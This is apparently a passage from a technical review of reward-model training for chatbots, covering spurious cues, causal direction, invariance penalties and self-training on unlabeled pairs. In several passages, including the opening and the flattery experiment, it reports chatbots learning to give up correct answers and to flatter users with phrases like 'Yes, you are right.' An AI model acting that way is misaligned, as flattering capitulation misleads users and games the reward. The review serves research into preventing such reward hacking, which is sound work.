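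The large Qwen model gives in 22.5 times as often as the small one, but the training data contains almost no examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of the full data set is conversations with several turns, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 conversations. The chatbot doesn't abandon a correct answer in any of those 11. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect, so the signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole data set. The pairs that GPT-4.1 judged also increased the behaviour, but by less than half as much as the full data set did.

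These studies trained chatbots with DPO and didn't test separate reward models. A reward model trained on the same pairs would have the same best-fitting reward, so it would probably pick up many of the same marks, but this is an inference.

### Unlabeled pairs and new generators

The first prediction is that unlabeled pairs from a recipe should help predict its labels. Curci and colleagues' formatting data offers some indirect support. They reduced the 11 features to two with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most and doesn't use labels. Winners and losers formed visibly separate groups. Unlabeled answers would therefore have revealed the groups, as in the label-first world, but learning from them would have made a model better at detecting formatting without making it better at judging maths.

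The prediction also has limited practical value, because label-first pairs come with their labels, and a developer who wants more pairs can generate them the same way. Unlabeled pairs would matter mainly if somebody published the texts without recording which model or instruction produced each one.

The second prediction is that a new generator changes P(text | label). In the earlier example, suppose a new model uses lists in 30% of answers when told to be harmless and 60% when told to be harmful. Of two equally safe answers, the one with the list now has a 22% chance of being the winner, while the old reward model still gives it 78%.

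Curci and colleagues' measurements of length show how large such changes can be. The winner was longer in 82% of pairs when a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters beat one with 0.6 billion, but in only 44% when an OLMo 2 model with 32 billion parameters beat one with 1 billion. A reward model that had learned from the Qwen pairs to choose the longer answer would do worse than chance on the OLMo pairs, even though the larger model wins in both data sets.

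*RLCD* tested its preference models on human comparisons from Anthropic, where both the answers and the labels came from new sources. The models trained on data from the smaller LLaMA matched the raters' choices 64.4% of the time on helpfulness but only 52.4% on harmlessness, close to chance. The test can't separate the effect of new generators from a difference between harmlessness as described in the instruction and as judged by the raters. But preference models trained on the smaller LLaMA's own judgments did worse, at 60.6% on helpfulness and 35.6% on harmlessness, so writing the text before choosing the winner did not guarantee robustness.

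### Modelling the text and inverting it

Since the label comes first, a developer could model the data in that order. A generative classifier learns P(text | label), what the text for each label looks like, and then uses Bayes' rule to get P(label | text). A standard reward model learns P(label | text) directly.

With contrasting instructions, the developer doesn't need to learn P(text | label), because the language model that wrote the answers can calculate it. The developer gives the model each instruction in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of the words in the answer. Suppose one answer has a log-probability of −80 under the harmless instruction and −84 under the harmful one, so s = 4. Another has −90 and −89, so s = −1. The first answer's s is higher by 5, so it wins with a probability of 99.3%. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*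 also uses a pair of contrasting prompts to score its language model's answers.

When the generator changes, the developer can recalculate the ratio with the new model's probabilities, without new labels, much as the developer in the two-world example could correct the slope from unlabeled pairs. A directly trained reward model would need new pairs and another round of training.

Blank and colleagues provide some evidence that the ratio predicts what a model learns from each new pair of generators. They derive the same log-ratio as the best-fitting reward for pairs with a fixed winner and loser model. To study one behaviour, they approximated it by the log-ratio of how often the two models give in to users. Across 15 chatbots, each trained on a different pair of models, this approximation accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the chatbots gave in. The study used the ratio to explain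 the behaviour of trained chatbots, not to judge answers, so the result doesn't show that a generative classifier would recognise quality more reliably under a shift.

It might not, because a perfect generative classifier calculates s exactly, including the 1.25 points for a bulleted list. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular process wrote the text, and when the processes differ in style as well as quality, the correct probability depends on both. The method is also of little use for texts that neither process would write, such as a human expert's answer, because the score then compares two tiny probabilities that may differ for irrelevant reasons. For pairs that raters have judged, a developer could still fit a distribution of winning texts, but it would mix the writers' habits with the raters' standards and would have to be fitted again if either changed.

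### Answers from other prompts

A more promising remedy is to construct pairs in which the unwanted marks don't predict the label. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this in *RRM* by moving answers between prompts. For each original pair, they drew two other pairs from the data at random, giving four answers to unrelated prompts. They labeled an answer written for the prompt as better than any of these four, even if raters had originally rejected it, and labeled two unrelated answers as a tie. The label thus depends on which prompt each answer was written for, and no one judges the new pairs.

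Suppose 60% of the original winners and 40% of the original losers use bold type, so bold type predicts 60% of the original labels. The two on-topic answers each beat the four unrelated ones, which makes eight new pairs. In these pairs, half the winning answers and half the losing answers are original winners, and the rest are original losers. Bold type therefore appears in 50% of each group and doesn't predict which answer wins. Across all nine pairs, its accuracy drops to 51%.

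Liu and colleagues argue that their method removes the effect of such marks on the label. By this calculation, it only reduces that effect, because the original pairs remain in the data. They kept only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model's prediction was off by at least 20 percentage points, so the actual balance will differ.

Average accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. It rose from 51.54% to 65.57% on a set of difficult chat questions but fell from 94.58% to 90.62% on reasoning. The new pairs teach a reward model to check that an answer fits the prompt, but they can't teach it which of two relevant proofs contains a mistake.

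Liu and colleagues also deliberately added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of winning answers. By Curci and colleagues' formula, the phrase predicts the label with only 55% accuracy overall. But if it never appears in losing answers, every answer containing it is a winner, so training strongly encourages an ordinary reward model to rely on it. The researchers then added the phrase to new answers at random and used each reward model to select the best of 8 or 64. The model trained with the additional pairs favored answers containing the phrase less than the ordinary model did.

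### Changing one attribute at a time

Pairs from two different models can differ in correctness, tone, length and formatting at once, and the label doesn't show which of these matters. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) instead edit a single answer. A language model lists the attributes that should determine quality for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one attribute and tries to leave the rest unchanged. The direction of the edit fixes the label, so an improved version beats the original and a worsened version loses to it.

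In an ideal edit, everything except the edited attribute is the same in both texts and cancels out of the comparison, including cues that nobody has thought of. Srivastava and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model in which each attribute is either present or absent. In that model, the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious cues. The proof assumes that editing an attribute doesn't change any spurious cue, but real edits often do. For example, adding missing facts usually makes an answer longer.

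To compensate, the researchers also show the model pairs of answers with an unrelated question and label them as ties. If a longer, more factual answer only ties with a shorter one when the question is unrelated, the model should learn not to reward length itself. The ties don't fully solve the problem, because a flexible model could still learn to reward length only when an answer is relevant.

The edits also leave signs of the rewriting model's style. If the edit improves the answer in a share u of the pairs and damages it in the rest, the rewritten answer wins in a share u of the pairs. By the same formula as before, signs of rewriting then predict the label with an accuracy of ½ + ½|2u − 1|. This is 50% if the two kinds of edit are equally common, but 80% if four out of five are improvements. Using both kinds is therefore important to the design.

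Srivastava and colleagues compared three reward models built on the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training data | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 97.90% | 63.64% | 77.48% | 85.88% | 81.22% |
| With answers from other prompts | 97.12% | 71.05% | 74.70% | 87.27% | 82.54% |
| With edited answers and ties | 97.54% | 72.30% | 87.14% | 94.39% | 87.84% |

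The edits helped most with safety and reasoning, where a small change in content can decide which answer is better. Moving answers between prompts raised the reasoning score and lowered the safety score, while Liu and colleagues found the reverse with other training data. Its effects on single categories therefore don't seem stable. Part of the gain from edits may come from knowledge in the model that made them, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. When a smaller open model made the edits, the average score was 85.15%, still well above the alternatives.

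Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, apply the idea to length. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers in two ways, changing only the length or only the content. Changing the length alone reversed a reward model's preference in 47% of about 50,000 pairs. The pairs all came from data in which the preferred answer was longer, so the figure doesn't apply to preference data in general.

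When the reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, but prefers B once A has been cut to B's length, Kim and colleagues add the shortened A and B to the training data, with B as the winner. This label comes from the reward model's judgment of finished text, so it isn't label-first. In a second kind of pair, the edit does fix the label, because the original answer always beats a version of the same length rewritten with worse content. Since the rewritten answer always loses, a reward model could do well on these pairs just by recognising GPT-4o-mini's editing.

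On human comparisons in which the better answer was clearly shorter, the new training raised a reward model's accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3%, about what random guessing would achieve. The model no longer favoured long answers, but it hadn't learned anything better to rely on, so it still couldn't predict which answer people preferred. Its average on RewardBench was also close to chance, at 48.6% before the training and 50.6% after.

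Even if an edit changes only the intended attribute, a fixed label doesn't show how much raters value that attribute relative to others. If more accurate answers always win and clearer answers always win, the labels record the developer's view that both qualities are good, but not which answer should win when one is more accurate and the other is clearer. Information about that trade-off has to come from the original human comparisons. A developer could instead show the edited pairs to raters. The text would then cause the label again, and because the two answers differ in only one attribute, the share of raters who prefer each version would measure how much that attribute matters to them.

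## Removing spurious cues: which penalty fits which direction

Edited answers change the training data so that a spurious cue no longer predicts the label. A developer can also leave the data unchanged and add a penalty to the training loss that discourages the model from using a particular cue. One penalty compares the model's scores for all texts with the cue to its scores for all texts without it. Another makes this comparison separately for each label. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows that the right choice depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

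### Counterfactual invariance

Their theory starts from stress tests, in which someone changes an irrelevant part of a text and checks whether the prediction changes. For example, replacing "Mexican food" with "Indian food" in a restaurant review shouldn't affect a model's estimate of how much the reviewer liked the meal. Let Z be the cue that shouldn't matter, and let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that a predictor f gives all these versions of the text the same prediction:

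f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Ordinary data contains only one version of each text, so a developer can't check invariance directly. Veitch and colleagues look for a consequence of invariance that a developer can check in ordinary data. They divide the text into three parts: one that the cue doesn't affect, one that the cue affects but that has no causal link with the label, and one that has causal links with both. If the cue is an answer's length, the first part might include whether its main claim is true, the second might be padding, and the third might be useful detail that takes up space. The developer doesn't need to identify these parts. An invariant predictor can use only the first, which we can call the cue-free part.

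### Why the direction matters

A cue can predict the label without affecting it, because of a confounder or selection. The causal graph determines whether an invariant predictor's scores are related to the cue.

Suppose a developer creates label-first data and adds the phrase "Yes, you are right" to 80% of winning answers and 20% of losing ones. An invariant reward model ignores the phrase and scores answers only on sound reasoning, which it detects in 70% of winners and 30% of losers. Of the answers with the phrase, 80% are winners, so the model detects sound reasoning in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of them. Of the answers without the phrase, it detects sound reasoning in 38%. Its scores therefore correlate with the phrase even though it ignores the phrase. The correlation disappears if we look at winners and losers separately, because the model detects sound reasoning in 70% of winners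 and 30% of losers with or without the phrase.

The opposite happens when the text causes the label and there is a confounder. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are in a good mood. They write cheerfully, get cheerful answers and approve of all of them. The other users get plain answers and approve only of the accurate ones. In both groups, half the answers are accurate. An invariant model that scores only accuracy gives cheerful and plain answers the same distribution of scores. But among approved answers, all the plain ones are accurate and only half the cheerful ones are. Approval is a common effect of accuracy and mood, so the two are correlated among approved answers.

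Under selection, a developer chooses which examples to keep based on both the cue and the label. This links the cue to the label and, through the label, to the cue-free part of the text. Comparing texts with the same label removes the link between the cue and the cue-free part, provided that the association is "purely spurious", meaning that these two parts together contain all the information that the text has about the label. Otherwise, the label could again be a common effect of the cue and the cue-free part.

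Veitch and colleagues prove the general result by reading these relations off the graphs.

| Causal structure | Condition that every invariant predictor meets |
|---|---|
| label → text | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |
| text → label, possibly with a confounder but no selection | f(X) is independent of Z |
| text → label, possibly with selection but no confounder, and a purely spurious association | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |

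To enforce these conditions, they use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions that is zero only if they are the same. For a cue that is either present or absent, the two penalties are

unconditional penalty = MMD(scores with the cue, scores without it)

conditional penalty = the same MMD among texts with one label + the same MMD among texts with the other.

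The developer multiplies one of them by a chosen strength and adds it to the usual loss.

The wrong penalty can do harm. In the example with the phrase, the unconditional penalty is above zero even for the invariant model. A model that gives one point for sound reasoning would have to deduct 0.24 points for the phrase just to equalise the average scores of answers with and without it. The model would then depend on the phrase again, but in the opposite direction.

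Fairness research uses the same two conditions. If Z is a person's gender, the unconditional one is called "demographic parity" and the conditional one "equalized odds". The two usually conflict, and by this theorem, how the data arose determines which one a counterfactually fair predictor meets.

### Independence without invariance

A model can meet the right condition without being invariant. Suppose half of all prompts are about maths, whatever the label and whether or not the answer contains the phrase. A reward model gives one point to maths answers with the phrase and to non-maths answers without it. Whichever label they have, half of the answers with the phrase get a point, and so do half of those without it, so the model meets both conditions. Yet adding or removing the phrase always changes the score.

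This example adapts a two-coin-flip example from Fawkes and Evans's *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023). They prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often a change in the cue can change a yes-or-no prediction. They also show that when all variables are discrete, an invariant predictor in almost every causal model can use only variables that the cue doesn't affect. If the cue affects all of them, an invariant predictor must give every text the same score. A cue such as writing style, which affects nearly every sentence, may come close to this case.

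Veitch and colleagues acknowledge the gap and argue that these conditions are about the best substitute for invariance that observational data can offer. Reward model developers can also edit a text and score it again, so they can train with a penalty and then use such edits to stress test the result.

### What invariance guarantees on new data

Suppose a model has to tell winners from losers in the data with the phrase. It can be right 80% of the time by following the phrase, or 70% by following the reasoning. If the phrase later appears in 20% of winners and 80% of losers, following the phrase will be right only 20% of the time, while following the reasoning will still be right 70% of the time.

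Veitch and colleagues' guarantee covers new data with the same causal graph and the same share of each label, where only the confounder or the selection has changed. Under certain conditions, the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss also has the lowest loss of all invariant predictors on the new data. When the label causes the text, no further condition is needed, because the label shares and the distribution of the cue-free part given the label both stay the same, so Bayes' rule gives the same predictions.

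When the text causes the label, the guarantee requires the association to be purely spurious. Any confounder must also affect the label additively, meaning it can't change how the text affects the label. The doctors who like jargon break this condition, because their expertise changes how jargon affects the verdict. Additive confounders, such as a user's general leniency, cancel out of comparisons anyway, so the guarantee seems to leave out the confounders that matter most for answer pairs, although Veitch and colleagues don't discuss comparisons.

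An invariant predictor also isn't always the best. If longer answers contain more useful detail and people everywhere value that detail, a length-invariant model loses information that would help on any data. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case loss if the earlier conditions hold, the association is purely spurious, and every value of the cue occurs with more than one label.

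### Tests on text with a known direction

Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties by training the language model BERT to classify texts. In one experiment, they added meaningless endings to common words in clothing reviews, so that the endings predicted the star rating. They treated the rating as a cause of the text. Swapping the endings changed the predicted label in 1.4% of reviews with the best conditional penalty and 2.8% with the best unconditional penalty. Strong unconditional penalties also greatly reduced accuracy.

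Two further experiments used the review's sentiment as the cue. When the label was the product's category, which causes the text, the unconditional penalty made predictions more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives. This may be the same overcorrection as in the phrase example. When the label was whether readers had found the review helpful, which the text causes, the unconditional penalty reduced this sensitivity. It also gave the best accuracy when the association between sentiment and helpfulness changed. However, the researchers created that association by requiring different numbers of helpful votes for positive and negative reviews, so the experiment only imitated confounding.

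MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, is the closest match to label-first preference data. Annotators received a sentence and a label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a second sentence to fit. They often used words such as "not" in contradictions, so a model can learn to rely on negation. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation that the model handled worst, while the unconditional penalty did not improve it.

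### Both penalties in reward models

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied the two penalties to reward models. In their causal graph, the text affects the label, and the cue also affects it directly because raters are biased. They derived only the unconditional penalty from this graph. They also tried a conditional penalty, which compares chosen answers with other chosen answers and rejected answers with other rejected ones, but their reason for it was practical, not causal. In each experiment, they used reinforcement learning to train a chatbot against the resulting reward model.

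The first experiment was about flattery. Each prompt contained a question and the user's tentative answer, which was correct. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer with 80% probability and to the rejected answer with 20% probability. They then sampled 50 answers to each test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase.

The discrimination experiment used 35,567 examples from HH-RLHF that mention characteristics such as age, gender or race. The researchers sorted them into 60 demographic groups and used the group as the cue. They then tested how much a person's age, gender and race influenced the chatbot's decisions, such as who should get priority for a kidney transplant. A lower score means less discrimination.

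| Measure | Ordinary reward model | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts where all 50 answers contain the phrase | 92.67% | 62.64% | 19.78% |
| Discrimination score | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.084 |

A third experiment tested whether chatbots associate a topic with a sentiment. The researchers filtered reviews so that, for instance, all the positive restaurant reviews mentioned food. The chatbot had to classify each review as positive or negative, and the correct answer was always the chosen response. The table averages the results for three topics in each data set. Bias is the average distance from zero, and accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the topic.

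| Reviews | Bias: ordinary | Unconditional | Conditional | Accuracy: ordinary | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| IMDB | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
| Amazon shoes | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% |

The conditional penalty gave the lowest bias for eight of the nine topics. On IMDB, it reduced accuracy to little better than guessing, but on the Amazon reviews, it was the more accurate of the two penalties. Wang and colleagues leave this trade-off to future work.

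In the last experiment, the cue was length. Chatbots trained with either penalty generally balanced quality and length better than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a direct deduction for long answers. Neither penalty was clearly better than the other.

### Do the results fit the theorem?

The results on flattery and discrimination can be read as support for Veitch and colleagues' theorem, though Wang and colleagues don't explain their results by causal direction. In the flattery data, the label determined the chance that an answer would contain the phrase, so within the chosen answers and within the rejected ones, the phrase is unrelated to the rest of the text. This independence is the conditional signature, and the conditional penalty worked better. In the discrimination data, people judged finished answers, so the unconditional penalty should fit if a confounder links the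 groups to the judgments, and it did work better.

The flattery result fits only loosely. By the earlier calculation, a fully enforced unconditional penalty should make the reward model deduct points for the phrase, so the chatbot should use the phrase less than under the conditional penalty. Instead, the chatbot used it more. Perhaps the unconditional penalty was too weak to outweigh the training objective of predicting the labels. The researchers tried strengths from 0 to 10 for both penalties and report averages over three runs of reinforcement learning.

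The measure also exaggerates differences. If the phrase were equally likely for every prompt, including it in about 97% of answers would put it in all 50 answers for 19.78% of prompts, and including it in about 99% would do so for 62.64%. The gap between the two penalties could therefore be much smaller than it looks.

The discrimination result is weaker still. Almost all of the unconditional penalty's advantage comes from one of six scores, the one for gender when only a person's name suggests it. On that score, the unconditional penalty got 0.070 and the conditional penalty 0.264. Across the other five, the unconditional penalty averaged 0.056 and the conditional penalty did slightly better, at 0.054. The theorem also hardly distinguishes between the penalties here. Wang and colleagues describe grouping the examples by prompt. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so every group has as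 many chosen answers as rejected ones. The group therefore can't predict the label, so any model that meets the conditional condition also meets the unconditional one.

The experiment on topics has the same limitation, because the topic is in the review, which both answers share. An ideal reward model would meet both conditions, because it would give every review one high score and one low score, whether or not the review mentions food. To follow Veitch and colleagues' conditional approach to sentiment, the penalty would have to compare positive reviews with positive ones and negative reviews with negative ones, not chosen answers with chosen answers. The penalties also had different strengths. On IMDB, for example, the unconditional penalty had a strength of 3 and the conditional one 0.3, so the drop in accuracy there may come from the choice of strength or from the penalty itself.

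Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) later found much smaller benefits from Wang and colleagues' method in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, testing it on similar data with a small reward model on top of BERT. They ran eight trials, chose the penalty strength that worked best, and then varied how well the cue predicted the label. The lowest accuracy for flattery was 54% with the penalty and 47% without it. For topics, it was 34% with the penalty and 31% without it, both worse than guessing. Ng and colleagues don't specify which of the two penalties they used, so their results can't show which one fits better.

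Another method offers indirect support for comparing answers with the same label. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a small classifier tries to detect the cue from the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the winner and the loser, and training penalises the reward model when the classifier succeeds. The difference is always winner minus loser, so in effect the penalty holds the label fixed. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the training examples, placing it in the winner 70% of the time. When they added the phrase to losing answers in the test, accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 79.7% for an ordinary reward model. They did not compare the penalty with an unconditional version.

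The right penalty can differ between cues in the same data set. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* added a stock opening phrase to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones in HH-RLHF. Raters had already judged these answers, so the text caused the label, and the label then determined where the phrase went. The paper aims for rewards that are independent of such cues overall, but by the theorem's logic, the reward should be independent of this phrase given the label. Overall independence would be the right goal for a cue that a confounder links to the raters' verdicts in the same data. The paper's method doesn't test this difference, because it separates useful from irrelevant features without using data on which answers contain the cue.

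A direct test could use data in which users approve or disapprove of single answers. In one version, researchers would wait until the answers had been rated, then add a phrase to most of the approved ones and few of the others. In the other, they would add the phrase before the ratings, mostly to answers that lenient users would rate. They would train chatbots with each penalty separately, over the same range of strengths, and count how often each chatbot uses the phrase. According to the theorem, the conditional penalty suits the first version and the unconditional one suits the second. In the first version, a strong unconditional penalty should also make the chatbot avoid the phrase, an effect that Wang and colleagues' experiment did not show.

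## Training a reward model on unlabeled answer pairs

When people judge finished answers, the text causes the label, so in theory extra unlabeled answers can't show a reward model what the raters like. Several methods nevertheless train reward models on unlabeled answers, and most reportedly improve accuracy. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) raised the average accuracy of three models by 10 to 15 points in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*.

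### A model that labels its own data

In self-training, a developer first trains a preference classifier on a few labeled pairs, then uses it to predict the winner of every unlabeled pair. The developer keeps the predictions with a probability of at least 0.8, adds those pairs to the labeled set as if the predictions were real labels, and trains again. He et al. did this three times, restarting from the original language model each round and carrying over only the data. By the last round, their Llama model was training on about 352,000 pairs, 88% of which it had labeled itself.

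The pairs for the Gemma and Llama models came from eight public preference data sets, with most of the labels hidden. PairRM, a small model that other researchers had already trained to compare answers, received no new human labels. The test was RewardBench, where random guessing scores about 50%.

| Model | Human-labeled pairs | Before self-training | After self-training | With all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
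| Gemma-2B | 175,000 (a quarter) | 52.44% | 62.54% | 65.76% |
| Llama3-8B | 43,750 (a sixteenth) | 68.83% | 84.19% | 86.21% |
| PairRM | None | 58.03% | 70.12% | Not tested |

Self-training closed 76% of the gap in score between training on a small share of the labels and training on all of them for Gemma, and 88% for Llama. The researchers gave Llama only a sixteenth of the labels because they expected little further gain from a model that had already seen a quarter. Llama scored 83.72% with a quarter of the labels and no self-training, so the unlabeled pairs helped it about as much as quadrupling its labels.

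PairRM's average accuracy rose because of safety, where it went from 39.80% to 88.91%. Its average over the other three categories barely changed, from 64.1% to 63.9%, and on Chat Hard, a set of difficult chat questions, its accuracy fell from 53.29% to 42.98%. He et al. attribute a similar weakness in Gemma to answer length. The ordinary chat questions favour longer answers and the hard ones favour simpler answers, so a small model that improves on one set can get worse on the other.

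The idea had already worked in robotics. In *SURF*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots with a reward model that compares two clips of behaviour. The reward model also labeled pairs from the robot's stored experience, and the researchers kept only labels with a confidence above 0.99 or, on some tasks, 0.999. They also cropped the clips at random, assuming that a small shift doesn't change which clip is better. On a window-opening task, the robot needed 400 comparisons to do as well as one trained on the true reward, while the method they built on had needed 2,500. On a walking task, the model's own labels helped even without the cropping.

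### Smaller gains in later studies

*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested He and colleagues' method on chatbots, using 611 labeled pairs from UltraFeedback. The scores show how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred each chatbot's answers in a standard test, after adjusting for length. The method scored 14.9% with a Mistral chatbot, below the 17.0% of plain DPO on the same labels, and 14.9% with a Llama chatbot, above DPO's 12.1%. With ten times as many labels, the method again did worse than DPO for Mistral and better for Llama.

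Their own method reached 26.7% with Mistral and 14.8% with Llama. It adds about 20,000 single answers from a chat data set, treats those scoring above a threshold as winners, and trains the chatbot to produce similar answers. In one example, the chatbot explains how to sew on a button by listing supplies and numbering the steps, much like an answer in the unlabeled data. A chatbot can improve this way by imitating good writing, without a better rule for telling good answers from bad ones.

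*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test because it compares the same reward model trained with and without unlabeled data. The model learns each user's taste from a few comparisons, then labels single answers from a shared pool separately for each user.

To judge a single answer, the model must compare the answer's score with a threshold that applies to every prompt. Training on comparisons doesn't set such a threshold, because it constrains only the difference between scores on the same prompt. Suppose the winner and loser score 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. The model has ranked both pairs correctly, but the first loser outscores the second winner. Xu and colleagues therefore add a penalty, the squared average of the two scores in each labeled pair, which centres the scores near zero.

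The table shows accuracy for users whose comparisons were part of the main training. The HelpSteer2 users are simulated, with preferences computed from human ratings of qualities such as correctness. The Reddit users are real people who compared summaries.

| Data | Labels only | Labels and centring | Labels and unlabeled answers | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, milder differences between users | 70.9% | 70.9% | 66.5% | 71.6% |
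| HelpSteer2, sharper differences | 65.4% | 65.5% | 62.5% | 66.0% |
| Reddit, 100 labels per user | 69.5% | 69.4% | 63.7% | 70.7% |
| Reddit, 150 labels per user | 69.0% | 69.1% | 62.5% | 70.9% |

Without centring, the unlabeled answers made the model worse. With centring, they improved it by 0.5 to 1.8 points, and by 0 to 0.6 points for new users. These gains are far smaller than those of He and colleagues, perhaps because this model started from much better features. Its input for each answer was the frozen internal representation from Skywork-Reward-V2, which is itself a reward model.

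### What the theory predicts for self-training

The two invented worlds from earlier show how self-training should depend on causal direction. In both, an answer's quality affects whether it wins and its formality doesn't. Suppose a few unlucky labels have left the developer with a rule that weights quality and formality equally. The developer uses this rule to label many new pairs, then sets each feature's new weight to the average of the winner's value minus the loser's.

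In the judgment world, the differences between answers are spread equally in all directions, so the average points in the same direction as the old weights and the new rule is as wrong as the old one. In the label-first world, the average is about (1.85, 0.48), which gives formality about a quarter of the weight of quality. The new rule picks the right winner 91% of the time, compared with 84% for the old rule and 92% for the best possible rule. It improves because the old rule's labels were mostly right, so the average reflects the real difference in quality between winners and losers, and there is no such difference in formality.

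Real answers differ more in some features than in others. If the differences follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ and the old weights are w, self-training produces new weights proportional to Σw. Suppose that formality has four times the variance of quality in the judgment world. Equal weights then become 1 for quality and 4 for formality, which makes the rule worse. In the same way, a model that relies slightly on length could come to rely on it heavily because answers differ so much in length. This would fit PairRM's lower score on Chat Hard, though He and colleagues didn't test for it.

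A learner that can perfectly reproduce its own labels gains nothing from training on them, whether learning runs in the causal or the anticausal direction. He et al. similarly warn that training on all the self-labels, without a confidence threshold, would only return the original model.

### Could the unlabeled pairs contain traces of the label?

The results would be less surprising if some of the unlabeled pairs were label-first. In HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, two of the eight sources used by He and colleagues, the answers existed before anyone judged them. The paper names the other six but doesn't describe how their labels arose, and it doesn't report the gain for each source separately.

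Developers mix the two kinds of data. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs, of which about 46,000 come from two collections that people judged. The rest include pairs in which a stronger language model wrote a deliberately bad answer and a weaker one wrote the good answer. Self-training on such a mixture could benefit only from the pairs whose labels were set before the answers were written.

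How the test pairs were made matters less, because the model doesn't learn from them, but it affects what a high score means. For example, RewardBench's successor combines AI judges' verdicts, correctness checks and human judgments, according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026).

Even judged pairs can contain traces of the label if somebody selects them by the verdict. Suppose raters in the judgment world call a pair a tie when its answers differ by less than 1 in quality, and the developer discards the ties. Among the roughly half of pairs that remain, the average squared difference rises from 2 to 3.8 for quality and stays at 2 for formality. These pairs therefore show which feature matters, even after the developer deletes every label. Discarding ties is common. The *Nemotron-Cascade* team did it. Xu and colleagues also did it with comparisons from Chatbot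 Arena before they hid the labels, although splitting the pairs into single answers would have weakened the trace.

Another possibility is a confounder, such as the expertise of users who judge answers to their own prompts. In He and colleagues' mixture, the source data set is a similar confounder, since each source has its own kind of prompt and its own standard for judging answers. A model can use unlabeled pairs to learn which prompts belong together, so that one label informs a whole group, but it still needs labels to learn each group's standard. The 43,750 labels probably covered every source already, so this kind of confounder seems unlikely to explain a gain of 15 points.

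In *SURF*, a program compared finished clips using a fixed formula, and there was no prompt, so neither label-first data nor a prompt writer's preferences can explain the results. Behaviour and preference were still linked, because the robot was learning from the reward model while it produced the clips, and its behaviour already reflected earlier comparisons.

One of Xu and colleagues' tests also avoids that link. It simulates users whose preferences are weighted combinations of ten reward models' scores for finished answers. After the researchers flipped 20% of the labels to make the task harder, unlabeled answers raised accuracy from 81.5% to 84.7%. Unless someone chose the candidate answers by their scores, the text causes the label in this test, and unlabeled text still helps.

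### Confident labels and imperfect networks

Self-labels can improve a network without adding any information about the raters. If a model gives an answer an 80% chance of winning, training it on a target of 80% changes nothing, because the prediction already matches the target. If the target is instead "this answer wins", the loss is −log p, where p is the predicted chance of winning. The slope of this loss with respect to the score difference is −(1 − p), or −0.2 here, so training makes the model more confident in its existing prediction. Park and colleagues call this a form of entropy minimisation, which means it discourages uncertain predictions.

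Training the model to be more confident assumes that most pairs have a clear winner. If they do, the extra confidence can help a network ignore chance quirks in a small or noisy set of labels. It is less suitable where people really disagree, as InstructGPT's contractors did on about a quarter of comparisons. In He and colleagues' study, Gemma's extra confidence seems to have been justified. Before self-training, the model was right more often than its probabilities implied, and afterwards its probabilities matched its accuracy more closely.

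Unlabeled answers can also indicate where a simple model needs to be accurate, as in the earlier example of a crude model that must use one probability for code and poems. *PerSPL* reports another result that fits this explanation. The gain of 3.2 points came from unlabeled answers by the same six language models as the labeled ones. When all the unlabeled answers came from two other models, the gain fell to 0.7 points. The simulated users' preferences were the same in both cases, so only the texts can account for the difference.

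This kind of help should fade as labels become plentiful. It is consistent with the theory, which is about information on the label rule and doesn't imply that a network will make the best use of its labels.

### What the network already knows

Pretraining may also teach a network a good deal about what people like, before any training on comparisons. Gemma's results on safety are hard to explain otherwise. After training on a quarter of the labels, its accuracy on safety pairs was only 31%, so it would probably have mislabeled similar pairs in the unlabeled data. Yet self-training raised its accuracy to 54%. Perhaps its labels for other kinds of pairs helped it recover what it had learned in pretraining, which the first round of training had obscured.

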